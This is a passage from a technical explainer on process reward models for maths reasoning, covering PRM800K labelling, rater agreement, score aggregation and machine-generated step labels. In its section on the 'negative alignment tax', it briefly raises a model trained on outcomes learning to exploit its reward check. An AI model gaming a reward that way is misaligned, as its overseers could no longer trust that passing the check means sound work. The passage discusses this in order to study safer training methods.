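Raters' time is limited, and labeling most wrong solutions is a poor use of it because the process reward model (PRM) already gives them low scores. OpenAI therefore looked for convincing wrong-answer solutions, which the current PRM scores highly even though their final answers are wrong. The wrong answer shows that the solution contains a mistake, and the high score suggests that the PRM missed it, so labeling the faulty step corrects the PRM's error. "Convincing" is a relative term, though, since the PRM had given the greatest-common-factor solution a score of only 0.011 and so had already detected its mistake.

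Uesato and colleagues used a cruder filter with a similar aim. They collected labels only for problems on which their supervised policy's majority vote was wrong, using three solutions per problem. Some of these solutions were still correct, so the raters saw both correct and incorrect ones.

OpenAI estimated that labelling convincing solutions with wrong answers is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random. The estimate comes from a smaller experiment in which a large PRM, already trained on human labels, supplied the labels in place of human raters. A small PRM scored how convincing each of 1,000 solutions to each problem was. The researchers then built training sets from the most convincing wrong-answer solutions (80%) and the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong (20%). They calculated the ratio by comparing how quickly results improved with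 more data under each method.

The researchers also tried retraining the small PRM on the new labels as they came in, but the resulting reward models were no better than those from a fixed selector. Although retraining ought to help, since a model's weaknesses change as it learns, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose.

The 2.6 figure does not measure savings in wages, because it came from using a PRM in place of human raters. A PRM takes no longer over a subtle mistake than an obvious one, but a person probably does, and convincing solutions are likely to contain subtle mistakes. The main collection also updated its selector between rounds, so it was more like the version that proved unstable than the one used for the estimate.

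The selection also affects what a PRM can learn. Solutions like response C to the cookie problem, which has a correct answer despite a bad addition, make step labels worth having, but a search for wrong answers will never pick them. The search does make the raters' job easier, because they know each solution contains an error and can look for it without first having to decide whether there is one.

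### What a 75% threshold allows

Requiring 75% agreement with the researchers sounds low, and how low depends on whether agreement is counted by solution or by step. If it is counted by solution, a rater could put the first mistake in the wrong place in one solution out of four and still qualify. If it is counted by step, the threshold is weaker than it looks, because a rater can agree on many labels without reading the solution. When the first mistake is at step 8, for example, a rater who marks every step positive agrees with the researchers on seven of the eight labels.

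Thirty questions are also a small sample. If each question counts as one verdict, a candidate whose long-run agreement is 65% has about a one-in-eight chance of reaching 75% on the test. The hidden checks in later rounds therefore mattered at least as much as the entrance test.

But the threshold is a minimum, and typical raters may do much better. Uesato and colleagues also removed raters below 75%, and the rest agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. The researchers note that this agreement is slightly inflated, because they measured it on the same problems they had used to remove raters. The problems were also grade-school arithmetic, mostly ones that the model tended to get wrong. Raters from the same project agreed far less about solutions with correct answers, with the kappa of 0.34 mentioned earlier.

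### Agreement on harder material

On harder problems, experts still mostly agree on whether a solution contains an error, but often disagree about where the error starts. For *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two people with doctorates in mathematics or similar qualifications independently judged 180 solutions to university-level problems, most of them proofs. Before their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues ran a smaller pilot in which six raters labelled the same 18 solutions.

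| Material | Agree on whether there is an error | Agree on the exact first wrong step | Agree to within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| University mathematics, with a reference solution | 89.4% | 52.8% | 76.9% |
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 85.9% | 43.4% | 64.3% |

The step figures for mathematics cover only solutions that both raters rejected, and their confidence interval is about 43% to 62%. Even the upper end is far below the 92% for grade-school problems. A one-step disagreement hardly matters to someone who only wants to discard bad solutions, but it matters for a PRM because one rater may mark a step correct that another marks wrong.

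Some of this disagreement is about the rules rather than the mathematics. In the physics pilot, the largest source of dispute was how to treat exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and abandons it. Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying and dropping an approach is fine, but a false claim made along the way is an error. OpenAI had likewise told its labelers to accept sensible false starts. But better instructions can't remove all of the disagreement. The main physics study used this rule and compared human labels with labels from a debate between two language models. When both sets marked an error, they marked the same step only 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% expected by chance.

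The people who labelled *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level expertise, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. This slowed them down and made their labels worse, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, the first three raters all chose the same step in only 47.8% of the faulty solutions to Omni-MATH problems and 66.7% of those to GSM8K problems. For solutions without errors, the agreement rates were 80.1% and 95.9%.

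When the first three raters disagreed, the researchers brought in up to two more, and they discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of their solutions this way. The agreement rates exclude these solutions, so the raters' initial agreement must have been even lower. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of solutions in logic and science, discarded only about 15%, but it required only two of three raters to agree.

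Benchmark creators can discard cases where raters disagree, but such cases usually can't be identified in a training set because most of its solutions have only one rater. In the data from Uesato and colleagues, for instance, about four-fifths of the problems were labelled by only one person.

### Without a trustworthy answer

Checking the final answer can catch errors that raters miss. In *ProcessBench*, raters occasionally agreed that a solution had no errors even though its final answer was wrong. The researchers discarded these cases, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the olympiad-level problems. Without an answer key, they would have gone into the dataset as correct solutions that three experts had agreed on. The raters also had reference solutions, so 1% is probably a low estimate of how often experts would miss errors on their own. Raters who judge proofs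 always work without a final answer to check against.

A wrong answer key creates the opposite risk, that a rater will look for a mistake in a correct solution. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven language-model judges correct physics solutions along with a wrong answer presented as certified. The share of solutions the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. People may be less suggestible than these models, but a rater who trusts the key has the same reason to look for an error.

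### Later use of PRM800K, and the cost of a label

Most later work has taken the PRM800K labels as given. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* calls them "gold" and draws about 345,000 of its 400,000 training examples from them. Nobody seems to have published an audit in which new experts relabel a random sample, but there is fairly good indirect evidence of the labels' quality. In late 2024, the *ProcessBench* team found that a PRM trained on these labels located errors better than the open PRMs the team tested, several of which had learned from machine-made labels. This shows that the labels are useful, but gives little indication of how many are wrong.

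The PRM800K labels also cover only one model's mistakes, whereas *ProcessBench* drew its solutions from 12 models. PRM800K's raters worked in early 2023, and newer models write longer solutions to harder problems, which take much longer to label. The rater of the greatest-common-factor solution produced seven labels in 4 minutes and 38 seconds, or about 40 seconds each. That is a single record, but labelling olympiad-level solutions is far slower.

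Pandit and colleagues employed 52 people to label solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 35 of them had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The labelers could use official solutions, the internet, mathematical software and language models. Grading a solution still took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63, with three rounds of review to settle disagreements. In total, the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes each. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, each label would cost about $16. At that pace, producing as many labels as PRM800K has would take more than 200,000 hours, or over a century of full-time work for one person.

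## How step labels become a score for a whole solution

A PRM scores each step, but comparing two solutions requires a single score for each solution. The rule used to combine the step scores can affect which solution ranks higher.

### Scoring a step

OpenAI collected PRM800K for an experiment in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). The PRM in that experiment is a language model that reads a problem and a solution and predicts the rater's label after the last token of each step. Each label is a single token, so the developers could train the model in the usual way, by raising the probability of the correct next token. One pass over a finished solution gives a prediction for every step.

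Line 2 of the solution to *x*² + *x* = 0 divides by *x*, and raters could reasonably mark it as positive or neutral. Suppose the PRM gives it probabilities of 0.55 for positive, 0.40 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. If the rater chose neutral, the training loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. When the PRM later scores solutions, the step gets 0.95 if neutral counts as positive and 0.55 if it counts as negative.

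Lightman and colleagues tried two ways of combining the step scores *p*₁ to *p*<sub>T</sub>:

$$S_{\text{product}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad\qquad S_{\text{minimum}} = \min_t \, p_t$$

The product estimates the probability that every step is correct, while the minimum is the score of the weakest step. They tested both rules, with both treatments of neutral, by choosing from 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 held-out MATH problems. These are the shares of problems for which the chosen solution had the right answer:

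| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst rules are only four problems apart. Lightman and colleagues used the product, with neutral as positive, for everything else.

### When the rules disagree

Similar totals can hide disagreements about individual solutions. Suppose one solution has twenty steps that each score 0.97, and another has three steps that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70.

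| Rule | Twenty steps | Three steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 0.69 | Three steps |
| Minimum | 0.97 | 0.70 | Twenty steps |
| Geometric mean | 0.97 | 0.88 | Twenty steps |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.70 | Twenty steps |

Multiplying the step scores penalises solutions with more steps. This is right if a score of 0.97 means a 3% chance of a new mistake, because the risk of at least one mistake over twenty such steps is 46%. But if the PRM gives 0.97 to any routine line, a solution scores lower just for showing more of its algebra. *CoLD* (2025) reports that PRMs also give longer steps higher scores, whether or not the steps are correct. Together, the two biases favour solutions written in a few long steps.

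The best rule also depends on what the labels mean. In the data from Uesato and colleagues, a step counts as correct only if every earlier step is correct. The last score therefore covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the product or minimum suits PRMs trained on human labels, while the last step's score works better for PRMs trained on estimates of whether a step will lead to the right answer. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) got slightly better results from the arithmetic mean but kept the minimum, on the principle that one error invalidates a proof.

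*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared rules for combining the same step scores, using a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team and 32 solutions to each problem in MATH-500. Selecting the solution with the highest product gave a different result from selecting the one with the highest geometric mean on 216 of the 500 problems. The selected solutions were right 372 times with the product and 369 times with the geometric mean. The rule therefore changes the reasoning a user sees far more often than it changes whether the answer is right.

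Zheng also deleted a step from one solution in each set and had the PRM score it again. Removing a step removes a factor below 1, which can raise the product even if the argument needed that step. The chosen solution changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two problem sets. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points, but only about one or two points for the Qwen PRM.

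### The 2023 comparison at large scale

Lightman and colleagues tested whether step labels produce a better reward model than answer labels. They trained a process reward model (PRM) on the step labels in PRM800K and an outcome reward model (ORM) on whether each solution's final answer matched the reference answer. They built both reward models and the solution generator from GPT-4 before any RLHF. When selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM chose a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting.

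The PRM was ahead however many solutions were sampled, and its lead grew with the sample size. A larger sample is more likely to include a rare correct solution. For example, the generator correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° only about 0.1% of the time, or roughly twice in 1,860 attempts. Majority voting has almost no chance of selecting an answer that rare, but the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

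Lightman and colleagues picked that example to show the PRM at its best, but they also printed mistakes it missed. One was in a problem where Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts five favourable outcomes out of 30 and answers 1/6. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour he received, so ten outcomes are favourable and the answer is 1/3.

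The PRM outperformed the ORM at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM, unlike the PRM, got slightly worse with more samples because the wider search found wrong solutions that the ORM scored highly.

The two models learned from different solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than the PRM's. The PRM trained mostly on wrong solutions chosen to be convincing. Training the ORM on the PRM's set alone would have skewed it towards wrong answers, and adding those solutions to the random ones did not improve it.

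### Three kinds of label on the same solutions

A second experiment removed this difference. As in OpenAI's test of how to choose solutions for labelling, the large PRM took the raters' place. A small model, pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4, wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The researchers then trained small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label:

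- **Step labels from the large PRM**, up to the first step it considered wrong. A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%.
- **One label per solution from the large PRM**, which was "correct" only if it accepted every step.
- **One label per solution from answer matching.**

When each reward model chose among 500 solutions, the models trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Those trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels came second, and those trained on answer matching came last.

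Answer matching does worse than the large PRM's whole-solution labels because it accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning. Those labels do worse than step labels because they don't show where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues think the PRM is strong mostly because step labels give that location. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling one more attempt as wrong gives a reward model little information.

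The measured advantage of process feedback therefore depends on the baseline. MATH suits answer matching because a program can check the answer to every problem. But Lightman and colleagues argue that MATH may also exaggerate the main weakness of answer matching, because flawed solutions reach the right answer unusually often. They consider the large PRM's whole-solution labels the fairer baseline for other fields, but leave readers to decide. The large PRM produces both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, and it may be more consistent than people, so the size of the gain may be different with human labels.

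### New exam questions

Some MATH problems were probably in GPT-4's training data. The researchers expected this to help all the methods equally, but they also tested the large models on exams published after that data was collected. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take for college credit, and two high school mathematics competitions, the AMC 10 and 12. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

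| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM did best on every exam, including two outside mathematics. Its lead over majority voting on the three AP exams is about ten questions out of 150, so the result for any single exam is weak evidence. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so its overall lead over majority voting comes entirely from the AMC questions.

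### Reconciling the result with grade-school mathematics

A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference between an ORM and a PRM on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, while PRM800K has 800,000. In a small-scale experiment by Lightman and colleagues, a little process feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and more process feedback did better.

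This is plausible, but the trend comes from MATH, and nobody in either project tested whether more step labels would have helped on GSM8K. Problem difficulty could also explain part of the difference. Grade-school solutions are short, and wrong steps in them seldom lead to right answers, so there are fewer errors that an ORM would miss.

### The "negative alignment tax"

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues claim that process feedback has a negative alignment tax because it is safer and works better. They hope this will encourage developers to adopt it.

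Lightman and colleagues' experiments support only the second half of the claim. The argument for safety is that process feedback rewards reasoning people endorse, while a model trained on outcomes may learn to exploit the check. But they never trained the generator with reinforcement learning, so they could not test whether it would exploit either reward. They also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, and did not measure whether the PRM's choices had fewer wrong steps or were easier to follow. The "negative tax" therefore combines a gain in choosing answers to mathematics and science questions with an untested argument about training. Lightman and colleagues say they do not know how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

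### Guiding a solution while it is being written

A PRM can also score unfinished solutions, so it can guide a search. In beam search, the policy might write 12 possible next steps for each of four partial solutions. The PRM scores all 48 candidates, the search keeps the best four, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. Some newer systems also use step scores to decide which finished solutions a model should revise and whether to keep the revision.

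Reasoning models make this harder because they often make a mistake, notice it and correct it. PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake, so they contain no examples of recovery. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a PRM that predicts two probabilities for each step. The break probability α is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid, and the repair probability β is the chance that it fixes reasoning that was not. The probability *v* that the reasoning is valid after step *t* is then

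$$v_t = v_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - v_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose the reasoning starts out valid (*v*₀ = 1) and the first step has a break probability α of 0.1, which leaves *v* at 0.9. The second step is probably wrong, with α = 0.8 and β = 0, so *v* falls to 0.18. The third step corrects it, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.9, and *v* recovers to 0.91. If β is always 0, the formula becomes the product rule, and the same solution ends at 0.18.

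Gan and colleagues compared reward models on MATH-500 with solutions from six generators, averaging over sample sizes from 8 to 128. A single sample was right 64.4% of the time. Best-of-N reached 69.1% with a PRM trained only on step labels from a fifth of PRM800K, 73.9% with a model trained only on outcomes, and 74.4% with their new PRM, which used both. For one generator, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, best-of-N with the PRM trained only on step labels reached 46.0%, below the 51.6% for a single sample.

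These results reverse the 2023 ranking of step and outcome labels, though the training sets again differ in size and content. Adding outcome labels also mattered more than allowing for repairs. The new PRM's best-of-N accuracy fell by 2.4 points without outcome labels and by 0.8 points without allowing for repairs. Removing the step labels lowered that accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it lowered the score by 9.6 points on *ProcessBench*, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. Step labels may now help more with finding errors than with choosing answers.

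### Against majority voting

Gan and colleagues did not report majority voting, a demanding baseline for a PRM because it requires nothing beyond the samples. In early trials, Zhang and colleagues used PRMs to choose among eight solutions to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over seven benchmarks, majority voting scored 66.2%, a PRM trained on PRM800K scored 64.9%, and two PRMs trained on machine-made labels scored 65.5% and 64.4%. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7% of problems, so better selection could have raised the scores. The team then released an improved PRM that outperformed other open ones.

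Zhang and colleagues also warn that best-of-N is a biased test of a PRM. A PRM should reject a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, but doing so earns no credit in this test and may lower its score. A PRM that accepts such solutions scores higher. In their trials, the PRM trained on PRM800K was the best of the three at locating errors, even though it did not choose correct answers most often.

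In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the Qwen team's largest released PRM, with 72 billion parameters, on solutions from two stronger generators, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and a Chinese olympiad. With 64 samples, the PRM and majority voting had identical accuracy in all six combinations of model and competition. With fewer samples, the PRM usually matched majority voting or did slightly worse.

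The difficulty of the problems seems to matter too, not only the strength of the generator. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that best-of-N with a PRM consistently beat majority voting on GSM8K. On MATH, best-of-N did better than majority voting with a strong PRM but worse with a weaker one. On a harder set, majority voting did best.

Uesato and colleagues used a compromise, a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. *SCAN* (2025) got better results by weighting each solution's vote by its minimum step score than by picking the solution with the highest minimum. Lightman and colleagues had also tried weighted voting, but saw no noticeable gain over using their PRM alone.

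### Verifiers that reason before they score

The PRMs described so far produce a score without explaining it. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) introduced models that write a check of the solution, then output "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the solution is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the score, and averaging it over several written checks reduces the effect of a mistake in any one.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to individual steps. They asked a reasoning model to check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 of its written checks whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. They then fine-tuned on these checks, which used about 8,000 step labels, or roughly 1% of the dataset. The resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, located errors better than a conventional PRM built from the same base model and trained on about 712,000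 labels. Filtering by human step labels was still important, because keeping checks that merely agreed with the final answer gave almost twice as many examples but a much worse verifier.

ThinkPRM also beat majority voting on 100 problems from MATH-500 and on the 2024 AIME. But the solutions came from ordinary instruction-tuned models, so these results do not show that it would help a strong reasoning model. It also generates thousands of tokens to check a solution that a conventional PRM scores in one pass. Its scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, which makes close solutions hard to rank, and after it marks one step wrong, it is more likely to reject the next one.

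Reasoning models can often find the first error in a solution without training on step labels. *ProcessBench* results combine accuracy on faulty and error-free solutions into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. Feng and colleagues measured 83.7 for QwQ-32B and 83.5 for DeepSeek-R1 when they prompted the models to find the first error, compared with 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter PRM. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reported a lower score for QwQ-32B with a single prompt, 74.5, but 79.3 when the model judged each step separately.

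Feng and colleagues then had both reasoning models choose among their own solutions. With 64 samples, this beat majority voting in three of the six combinations and tied in the other three. The gains were small, at most two AIME questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. On the hardest problems, the models accepted far too many of their own incorrect solutions. For one olympiad problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, but only two of those 55 were correct.

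## Step labels produced without human raters

Expert labels for olympiad-level solutions take 16 minutes or more per step, which makes them too expensive to collect in bulk, so many developers train PRMs on machine-generated labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method, which needs only a language model and the answer to the problem. It counts a step as good if a model can still reach the right answer from it.

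### Labelling a step by its continuations

To label a step, a model called the completer reads the problem and the solution up to that step, then writes the rest of the solution *N* times. A program compares the final answer *a*<sub>j</sub> of each continuation with the known answer *a*\*. The soft label is the share that match:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

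The hard label is 1 if any continuation matches and 0 if none does.

Suppose a solution to the cookie problem miscalculates 8 × 12 as 86, and the completer writes eight continuations from each step:

| Step | Continuations that reach 6 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| 8 × 12 = 86 cookies | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 | No |
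| 86 ÷ 16 = 5.375, so 5 each | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | No |

From the second step, the completer usually continues with 86. But in three of the eight continuations, it redoes the multiplication because 86 cookies do not divide evenly among 16 people, and reaches 6. The incorrect step therefore scores 3/8 and gets the same hard label as the correct step before it.

Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and trained their PRMs on the hard labels. Choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the PRM picked a correct answer for 44.5% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. With a stronger generator, DeepSeek-67B, its lead over majority voting shrank to 1.6 points. The PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to having four times as much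 data, and to the mismatch between PRM800K's GPT-4 solutions and the Llama solutions in the test.

The method saves wages but uses a lot of computation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, point out that a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. They estimate that collecting labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

### Why the fraction does not measure correctness

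The 3/8 estimates the chance that this particular completer will still reach the right answer, a quantity called a value in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM should instead evaluate whether the current step is right, whatever happens later.

A correct step can have a value near zero. The generator that Lightman and colleagues used solved the tan 100° + 4 sin 100° problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If a completer is no better, there is a more than 99% chance that all eight continuations from an accurate restatement of that problem will fail and the restatement will get a 0.

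Wrong steps can also get a hard label of 1, and this becomes more likely with more continuations. If the completer recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and nearly 100% with 64. Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from their 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as continuations were added, but reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

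The 86% was measured on grade-school problems, with a completer trained on the same questions. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed those questions from its training data, the labels became markedly worse. A stronger completer would wrongly label fewer correct steps 0, but it would also recover from more mistakes, so incorrect steps could still get a hard label of 1.

### ProcessBench: a test against expert labels

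*ProcessBench* tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The model must give that step's number, or −1 if every step is correct. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions in each set have the right final answer.

One problem is to find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then uses the equation cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and leads toward 28 instead of 152. The experts marked that equation as the first error.

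Models differ in how often they start a new line, so the researchers had a language model divide the solutions into steps of more even size before the experts saw them. The experts still agreed less often on harder problems, so the benchmark's labels are less certain there.

The score for each problem set is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on faulty solutions (*a*) and one on error-free solutions (*b*):

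$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

A model that accepts almost everything does badly. With 4% accuracy on faulty solutions and 95% on error-free ones, it scores 7.7.

In the original tests, the Math-Shepherd PRM averaged 31.5 over the four sets, with its score falling from 47.9 on GSM8K to 23.8 on Omni-MATH. A PRM that the benchmark's developers trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5. GPT-4o, which they prompted to look for errors, averaged 61.9, and the reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9.

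### Continuations, a model judge and people compared

Zhang and colleagues, from the same Alibaba team, then compared three sources of labels. They used continuations to label 860,000 solutions, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model, judge every step of the same solutions. They also trained PRMs on the original Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K. The middle columns below show *ProcessBench* scores, and the last column shows average accuracy when each PRM chose among eight solutions.

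| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (new data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

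The two PRMs trained on the new data give the most direct comparison, because only their labels differ. The one trained on continuation labels did better on GSM8K but much worse on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, it accepted only 54.4% of error-free solutions, while the judge-trained PRM accepted 95.4%. This would be expected if completers often fail to reach the right answer from correct steps on hard problems. The PRM trained on human labels did best overall with the least data, but its training problems and solutions were also different, so the labels may not fully explain its lead.

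The ranking is quite different for best-of-8, where the PRM trained on the new continuation labels did best. Best-of-8 counts right answers, and continuation labels estimate whether a right answer will follow. On *ProcessBench* solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the Math-Shepherd PRM located the error only 13.9% of the time, against 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues also found that several open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which means these PRMs were working largely as ORMs.

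The team got better results by combining two imperfect labellers. It kept a solution only if the continuations and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000. A released PRM with seven billion parameters, trained on data filtered this way, scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge that had helped to label its data.

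Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, which required more than one of the eight continuations to succeed. Results got worse each time the required number rose, so the best rule was the lenient one, which requires only one success and therefore accepts the 3/8 step. Presumably a stricter rule rejects too many correct steps on hard problems, which does more harm than accepting some wrong ones.

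### Step scores hidden in an outcome model

Yuan and colleagues get step scores without labelling any steps, by changing how an ORM computes its reward. They start with two copies of a language model, train one (π<sub>θ</sub>) and leave the other (π<sub>ref</sub>) as it was. The reward for a solution *y* compares the probabilities that the two assign to it:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

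Training on outcome labels raises this reward for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward for the whole solution splits into a reward for each step:

$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05. A step's reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035, if the trained copy assigns the step twice the probability that the reference copy does, and about −0.035 if it assigns half the probability.

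The running total after any step provably lies between the average and the maximum reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. The average corresponds to the soft label and the maximum to the hard label, so the implicit score estimates the same kind of quantity with less computation, but it still doesn't measure whether a step is correct. On MATH, it was better at choosing among samples than the paper's own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it.

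Cui and colleagues (2025) used implicit rewards for reinforcement learning in the PRIME training method. PRIME derives step rewards from outcome labels while the policy trains, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only for tasks with two possible outcomes, such as right or wrong.

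Implicit rewards are poor at locating errors. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an implicit PRM on 197,000 outcome-labelled solutions. It scored 41.5 on *ProcessBench*. The same Qwen3 model scored 63.8 without further training when prompted to check each step.

### Labels from a model's own likelihoods

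Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace the continuations with a direct reading of the model's probabilities. Their label measures how much step *s*<sub>i</sub> raises the probability of the known answer *A*, compared with *M* wrong answers *Ã*<sub>m</sub>:

$$r_i = \log \frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

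Here *q* is the problem. Suppose a step in the cookie problem raises the probability of the correct answer, 6, from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of the only wrong answer considered, 3, from 0.4 to 0.1. The label is then ln 3 − ln 0.25, or about 2.5. In practice, Lee and colleagues used four wrong answers, mostly sampled from the model itself, and rescaled the results to lie between 0 and 1.

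Labelling took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than with eight continuations per step. The resulting PRM was also better at finding errors, scoring 58.8 on PRMBench against 38.8 for the PRM trained on continuations. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRMBench as containing errors planted by a language model and checked by people. The labels were noisy for the first steps of a solution, where the model is still far from an answer. Using continuations for the first step and likelihoods for the rest raised the PRMBench score to 60.7 and still saved 70% of the time.

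The formula rewards any step that makes the right answer more likely, even if the step is unsound. Response C's mistaken 4 + 2 = 6 could easily get a high label because it contains the correct number. A true but redundant step barely changes the probabilities, so it gets a low label.

### Formal tools as step labellers

A program can directly check whether a step is correct if the step is written in a formal language. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models write solutions in formal languages and checked every step with Z3, an automatic logic solver, or Isabelle, a proof assistant.

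In their example, the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and the task is to decide whether C follows. A model's solution has two steps:

1. A implies B, and A is true, so B is true.
2. B is true, and A implies B, so C is true.

To check a step, Z3 looks for a case where everything the step cites is true and its conclusion is false. Step 1 has no such case, so it is correct. Step 2 has one, with A and B true and C false, so it is wrong. It should have cited "B implies C". Labeling the step from continuations would probably miss this error, because C does follow from the premises and a completer could still reach the right verdict.

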